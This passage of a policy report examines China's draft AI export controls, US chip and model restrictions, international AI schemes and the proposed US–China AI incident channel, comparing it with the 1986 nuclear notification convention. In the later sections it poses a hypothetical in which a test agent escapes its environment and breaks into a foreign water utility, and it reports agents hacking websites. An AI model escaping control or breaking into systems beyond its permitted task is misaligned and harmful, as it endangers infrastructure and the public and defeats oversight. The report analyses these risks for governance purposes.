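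The digest also reports that the commission cited the existing export catalogue and rules on foreign investment and data exports. ChinaTalk says the decision relied on investment review instead. The catalogue may have been only a secondary basis for the decision, which would help explain why the ministry now wants clearer rules for similar deals.

The unfinished separation suggests that Manus might have been in a stronger position if it had cut its ties with Beijing before agreeing to the sale. Announcement 48 would make such a separation harder. A Chinese agent start-up that transfers its software to a new parent company in Singapore must already register the transfer if the software meets one of the draft's thresholds for agents. Once the catalogue is final, it would need a licence. Beijing could therefore block the transfer without waiting for a foreign buyer to appear.

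The controls could encourage ambitious founders to leave China sooner or to start their companies elsewhere. A start-up that moves before its software meets a threshold may need no licence under the new entries, and technology it develops entirely abroad would be harder to treat as Chinese.

The Manus case is poor evidence that developers relocate to escape disclosure rules, because China had no clear rule requiring them to report dangerous capabilities. Moving made Manus a Singaporean company on paper, but Beijing could still act because it had authority over the technology and the affiliated companies that remained in China.

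The reversal may have reduced what the public could learn about Manus. Meta publishes a safety framework that might have covered the agent under Meta's ownership. Beijing's decision kept the technology out of an American company but did not require Manus to publish anything.

### American controls on chips and models

The United States has limited offshore development by controlling access to chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies US competition with China, found that Chinese actors were using cloud services to get around these controls. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

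The Chinese draft offers automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad. A company could get Beijing's permission to send its technology to such a centre, but American policy could still prevent it from using the American chips it needs there.

The American rule has probably already had some effect, since limits on rented chips were among the reported reasons for the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. Slower development would give other countries more time to prepare, but they would not know what to prepare for unless someone tested the models. If Chinese developers moved more training back to China, foreign data-centre operators would no longer see some large training runs.

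The United States and China have both treated AI models as exports, but their restrictions differ. In June, Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, hosted models whose weights foreign users had never had. China's draft would control the transfer of weights and other core technology, but not the use of hosted models. This is easier on foreign customers. It also lets foreign attackers use hosted models, though the developer can monitor them and close their accounts.

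The American order was harder for companies to anticipate than China's controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the order. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it inform a particular company that certain exports need a licence. China published numerical thresholds and gave the public 30 days to comment, although its "global leading" test is vague and its registration duty began the same day.

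### What other governments learn

China's draft controls could encourage companies to test for dangerous capabilities, even though they impose no general duty to test. A company that wants to export a vulnerability-finding system has to decide whether the system meets the draft's benchmarks. If the company registers it under the entry for such systems, the ministry learns that the company thinks it meets them. None of the Chinese rules on filing or incident reporting clearly gave the state that information.

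The ministry would still learn little about a model's dangerous capabilities, because the information that companies must register mostly concerns the technology and the deal. A developer could register a model because it has 2 trillion parameters without having tested whether it can break into a network. Officials could ask for more information before granting a licence, but an automatic licence gives them little time to study it.

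Foreign governments don't receive the registrations. Under the draft, a new model can reach another country with an export licence but no safety results, and the licence wouldn't show that Chinese officials had judged it safe. The ministry said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading or escaping control. It also promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for technology sharing and joint rule-making. Neither statement commits China to sharing a model's test results.

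If Beijing later restricted open releases, dangerous capabilities might spread more slowly, but foreign testers would lose their best way of examining Chinese models. They would have to use hosted versions, which limited the British and American tests of Kimi K3. Unless Chinese developers or officials shared test results in place of the weights, other countries would know less about the models that Beijing considered most important to control.

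## International instruments and the US–China channel for AI incidents

None of the five main international schemes on AI requires a developer or a government to tell another country what a model can do. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, which might let each warn the other when something goes wrong. Each government has published one sentence about the channel, and neither sentence defines "incident".

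### Five schemes and their members

| Scheme | Binding? | Is China in? | Is the United States in? | Must anyone disclose capabilities or incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify it, once five have done so | No | Signed in 2024, but bound only if it ratifies | No |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | No | No | Yes | No, companies describe their practices |
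| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | No | Yes | A UN member, but voted against the panel's line-up | No |
| International network of AI institutes (2024) | No | No | Yes | No, testers compare methods |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed 2025) | Not as proposed | Yes, as its sponsor | Unlikely to join | Not as proposed |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened its AI convention to countries outside Europe. States that join must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and report periodically to one another on what they have done. The convention only encourages them to share information about particular risks. It leaves out national defence, lets states exempt national security work, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, except for tests that could themselves interfere with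 people's rights. The convention might therefore apply to an unreleased agent that broke into a foreign hospital during a test, but it would not require the developer's government to tell the hospital's government.

Under the Hiroshima framework, companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers. Companies explain how they look for dangers and handle incidents, but they don't have to list their incidents or give test results for a named model.

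The UN panel's 40 experts summarise existing research. They can't demand test results from developers, so they depend on what companies and testers publish. The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments discuss AI policy. Both cover only non-military AI.

The network of AI institutes comes closest to practical measurement of dangerous capabilities, because its members include CAISI and UK AISI. The members run joint exercises to check whether their tests give consistent results. China is not a member, so Chinese testers who want other countries to recognise their results have to arrange that outside the network.

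China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit* (Regan, 2025) describes how, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, Xi Jinping called for a global body to govern AI. Donald Trump had left the country before the meeting. At the following year's summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

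Only the UN scheme includes both the United States and China, and it requires nothing of their developers. Any agreement that the two biggest AI powers both keep will therefore probably have to start as a bilateral one.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A week later, Concordia AI reported that China and the United States had launched an AI dialogue and that Chinese experts were cautiously optimistic about it. The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI or the dialogue. The think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* that neither government's account explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

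Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September was the first summit whose published results included the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on an incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the visit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three researchers at the American Institute for Security and Technology, was published on the last day of the visit and stated that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its fact sheet late that night.

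Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version of the agreement in the seventh of its eight points. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or "SI", instead of AI.

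The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry was more careful and said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is harmless if both governments mean AI in general. But researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and by that definition a break-in at a power company by an ordinary AI agent would not count as an "SI incident". A working agreement would need one definition in both languages.

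Both governments committed to establishing a channel but did not announce that one was already working. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to the Chinese statement, the two militaries separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI agent got into a military network, officials might not know which of the two arrangements applied.

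Chinese leaders described the dialogue mainly as a way to stop people from misusing AI. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries would use the dialogue to prevent "misuse and abuse", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi's call for human control over AI better fits the danger of an agent escaping during a test, which is not misuse or abuse in the usual sense because nobody has told the agent to attack anyone.

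### Bessent's account and the Shenzhen meeting

In early November Bessent gave the clearest American account of the talks' purpose. He expected the two governments to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This is closer to capability disclosure than anything in the September texts, but exchanging best practices means sharing methods. An American official could explain how CAISI tests whether a model can build exploits without revealing how any unreleased American model scored, and a Chinese official could do the same.

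Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes remarks on AI only to Xi, who said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention the incident channel or military decisions. The United States had not published its own account by the following day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

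That afternoon Vladimir Putin joined them, and the three leaders issued a declaration. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists its four subjects as UN reform, energy supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear war. AI is not among them. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

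Trump and Bessent made the larger claims about AI in spoken remarks on 20 November. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that this was not in any written statement released after the talks.

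| Occasion | In published texts | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The White House fact sheet does not mention AI | – |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Xi and Wang: prevent misuse and abuse |
| Early November | – | Bessent: exchange best practices for testing models |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Xi: guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control | Trump: joint guardrails. Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

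Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in the same interview. According to The Straits Times, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not, depending on what counts as major.

The word "involved" is also open to interpretation. An officer who approved 500 targets in a minute because a computer had recommended them would have been involved in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless the limits are clear, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

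After President Joe Biden met Xi in Peru in November 2024, the White House published a statement that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Slovak newspaper Pravda reported in *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. The statement covers only that decision, but outsiders can read it and quote it to either government. The understanding that Bessent described would cover far more, though its content depends on his memory of a conversation. Xi's published words in Shenzhen are consistent with Bessent's account, but they are weak evidence of a new military promise because Xi had said much the same about human control in September.

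Observers disagree about how much the meetings achieved. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the improvement in relations more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University expected summits to bring no substantive change. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump could approve the talks because he was confident of being ahead, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, similarly said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage.

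If Chan and Cui are right, an American president who felt the American lead slipping might become less willing to talk just as Chinese models became more dangerous. Disputes over chips could also interrupt the talks. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate against new American chip restrictions, and the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

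### An escaped agent in the other country's infrastructure

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into a Chinese water company's control network. Nobody ordered an attack, and the developer has not noticed yet.

Chinese officials would probably know about the intrusion first. Under China's deadlines for the gravest cyber incidents, Beijing would hear within 90 minutes of the water company discovering it, while California's law would give the developer up to 15 days to report. For part of that time, the Chinese government would have evidence of an attack but no explanation for it, and the American government might not know about it at all.

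The researcher Christopher LaRoche described this danger in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists four days before the Shenzhen meeting. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The scenario is realistic, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

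#### What counts as an incident

The September texts don't define the term. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. The water company's case seems an obvious one, but small changes make it less so:

- The agent scans the network for weaknesses and fails to get in.
- The agent gets in, copies some files and leaves without disrupting the water supply.
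- A criminal in a third country attacks the water company with a Chinese open-weight model running on American servers.
- The developer stops the agent before it reaches the internet, but finds that it could have broken into networks like this one.

The criminal's attack shows that "an agent from one country" can refer to the country of the developer, the operator or the servers. These would usually be the same for a closed model under test, but with open weights they can easily be three different countries. If the developer's country were held responsible, Beijing would have to answer for everyone who misused a Chinese model, even though it could not recall the model. The operator's country is a better choice because its authorities may be able to make the operator stop.

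If the agent never reaches the internet, the developer has discovered a dangerous capability, though no other country has suffered an incident. A warning to China would be most useful at this point, before anyone is harmed, but this is also when the word "incident" gives the least reason to send one.

#### Who calls whom

Neither government has named the office that would make or answer a call. Bessent led the American preparations, but the Treasury does not run the country's cyber defences, and Trump had recently replaced the White House's cyber director. In China, the Cyberspace Administration and the police would receive the water company's report, while the foreign ministry published the agreement. The Ministry of State Security would know a lot about foreign intrusions, but American officials might hesitate to tell an intelligence service how an intrusion had succeeded.

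Which side should call first is also undefined. The Chinese government knows that someone has broken in, and the American developer may know why. If Beijing calls first, it reveals that it has detected the intruder, which a real attacker would want to know. If Washington calls first, it admits responsibility for an event that the Chinese might never have noticed or traced. Both therefore have a reason to wait unless the rule clearly requires one of them to call.

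Even a clear rule fails if the other government doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, saying the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. In a crisis over an escaped AI agent, the victim's government would be similarly angry when it most needed to answer a call.

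A US–China channel could be useful before the two governments agree on every definition. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they specified the equipment and left "emergency" undefined. Officials who can call about anything don't have to decide first whether an event qualifies. But such a channel doesn't oblige either government to call, so one that would be embarrassed by an incident can stay silent without violating the agreement.

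#### What the caller must say

The published texts do not require any specific information. To stop the agent quickly, the water company would need to know which addresses the agent was using, which passwords it had stolen, whether other copies were running and how to shut them down. The Chinese government would also want to know who was running the agent and whether anyone had told it to attack.

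Some of this information is dangerous to share. If the agent got in through a zero-day, a full explanation would give the Chinese state an unpatched flaw it could use against other countries. The American licensing rule on sharing vulnerability details might also stop the developer from explaining the break-in directly to Chinese officials. A caller could instead tell the water company to disconnect the affected product and give the details only to its maker. That would protect the water supply, though a capable intelligence service would then know which product to search for flaws.

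Similar difficulties would arise if a Shanghai company's agent broke into an American hospital. The company might have no clear duty to tell even its own government, and American officials might call Beijing about an agent that nobody in the Chinese government had heard of. If Chinese officials truthfully said they didn't know about it, Washington might not believe them.

#### How the other side could check

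Neither government has described any way to verify what a caller says. The water company could check the times, addresses and commands in the American account against its own records, and a match would show that the caller knew about this agent. But a spy agency that had sent the agent deliberately would have the same records, so a match wouldn't show that the break-in was an accident.

A government that calls to say an incident was an accident is more convincing if it also does something an attacker would be reluctant to do. Suppose Beijing considers an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely before Washington calls. It expects Washington to call after every accident, but also to make the same call in 80% of deliberate attacks. The call then lowers the probability of a deliberate attack only from 50% to 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8). Suppose Washington also shuts down the AI agent and hands over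 everything the agent stole, which it would always do after an accident but in only 10% of deliberate attacks. The probability then falls to 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the two governments should agree on actions as well as words.

Independent investigators could also help by examining the developer's records and interviewing its staff, but neither country has promised to admit them, and the records might reveal trade secrets or details of other tests. In a fast-moving crisis, investigators would arrive too late to influence the first decisions.

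### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

Governments have solved parts of this problem before. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. In September states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect the next month. China and the United States are both parties.

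| | US–China AI channel | 1986 nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Undefined | An accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material across a border and could affect safety in another state |
| Who calls whom | Undefined | The state responsible for the facility or activity tells affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| What the caller must say | Undefined | At once: the time, place and nature of the accident. Then: the cause, the size of the release, the weather, protective measures and updates |
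| How others can check | Undefined | No inspections, but other states can measure the radiation |

The convention's definition doesn't specify how much radiation would matter for another state's safety, so the state that has the accident must decide. It does establish which state has the duty to notify, because the duty follows jurisdiction and control. A similar rule for AI would bind the country where someone is running the agent, whoever built the model. It would also cover an accident that is only likely to cross a border, so the United States would have to notify China when it learned that an agent had escaped, without waiting for the agent to reach China.

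The rules on who contacts whom are the easiest to copy. Each state names a contact point in advance, and a state that would rather not call a rival directly can send its warning through the IAEA. No AI body relays warnings this way. The UN panel summarises research, and the network of AI institutes excludes China, so the United States and China would have to choose a neutral body or warn each other directly.

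The convention's two-stage message would also suit AI incidents. A government could report within minutes that an agent had escaped control, list the addresses it was using, and explain the cause later. Sharing details is riskier with AI than with nuclear accidents. The details of a radiation leak help neighbours protect themselves and are of little use as a weapon, but the details of how an agent broke into a network can help attackers as well as defenders.

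The comparison is weakest on verification. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident with its own instruments, and wind patterns helped show where the radiation came from. An AI agent, by contrast, can operate through servers in several countries and leave records that look like those of a human hacker. Hugging Face, for example, detected the agents that attacked it but could not identify the model behind them.

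Even good detection doesn't guarantee that a state will admit to an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a radioactive form of ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the area of a Russian nuclear plant, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state sent a notification. The levels in Europe were too low to be dangerous, which may have put the release below the convention's threshold. The case still shows how an incident could go unreported under an AI version of the convention if each state judged for itself whether its own incidents were serious enough to report.

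The convention is also mainly about accidents. It lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five official nuclear powers have said they intend to. A similar AI agreement would not make Iran report a deliberate attack on French refrigerators, or make an American or Chinese spy agency reveal its operations. It could still make attacks easier to recognise, since a state that received no warning during a serious break-in would have more reason to suspect that it was deliberate.

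The nuclear convention protects any party that an accident may affect, while the US–China channel would connect only two countries. When OpenAI's agents got into the Australian data portal, a call from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia. Two governments can agree on a channel more easily than a hundred can, and other countries could join it later. Until then, most countries would have to rely on the developer, the press or an ally to warn them.

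Even an exact copy of the 1986 convention for AI would not cover capability disclosure. The convention obliges states to report accidents, but not weaknesses in reactors that have not yet had one. Soviet engineers had known since 1983 about the design flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl explosion, and the convention would not have required them to tell anyone. Governments addressed that gap in a separate treaty, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which China and the United States both joined. Its members submit regular reports on the safety of their nuclear power plants, which other members can question. Under an AI equivalent, the two countries would question each other about test results before a release, which goes well beyond the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described.
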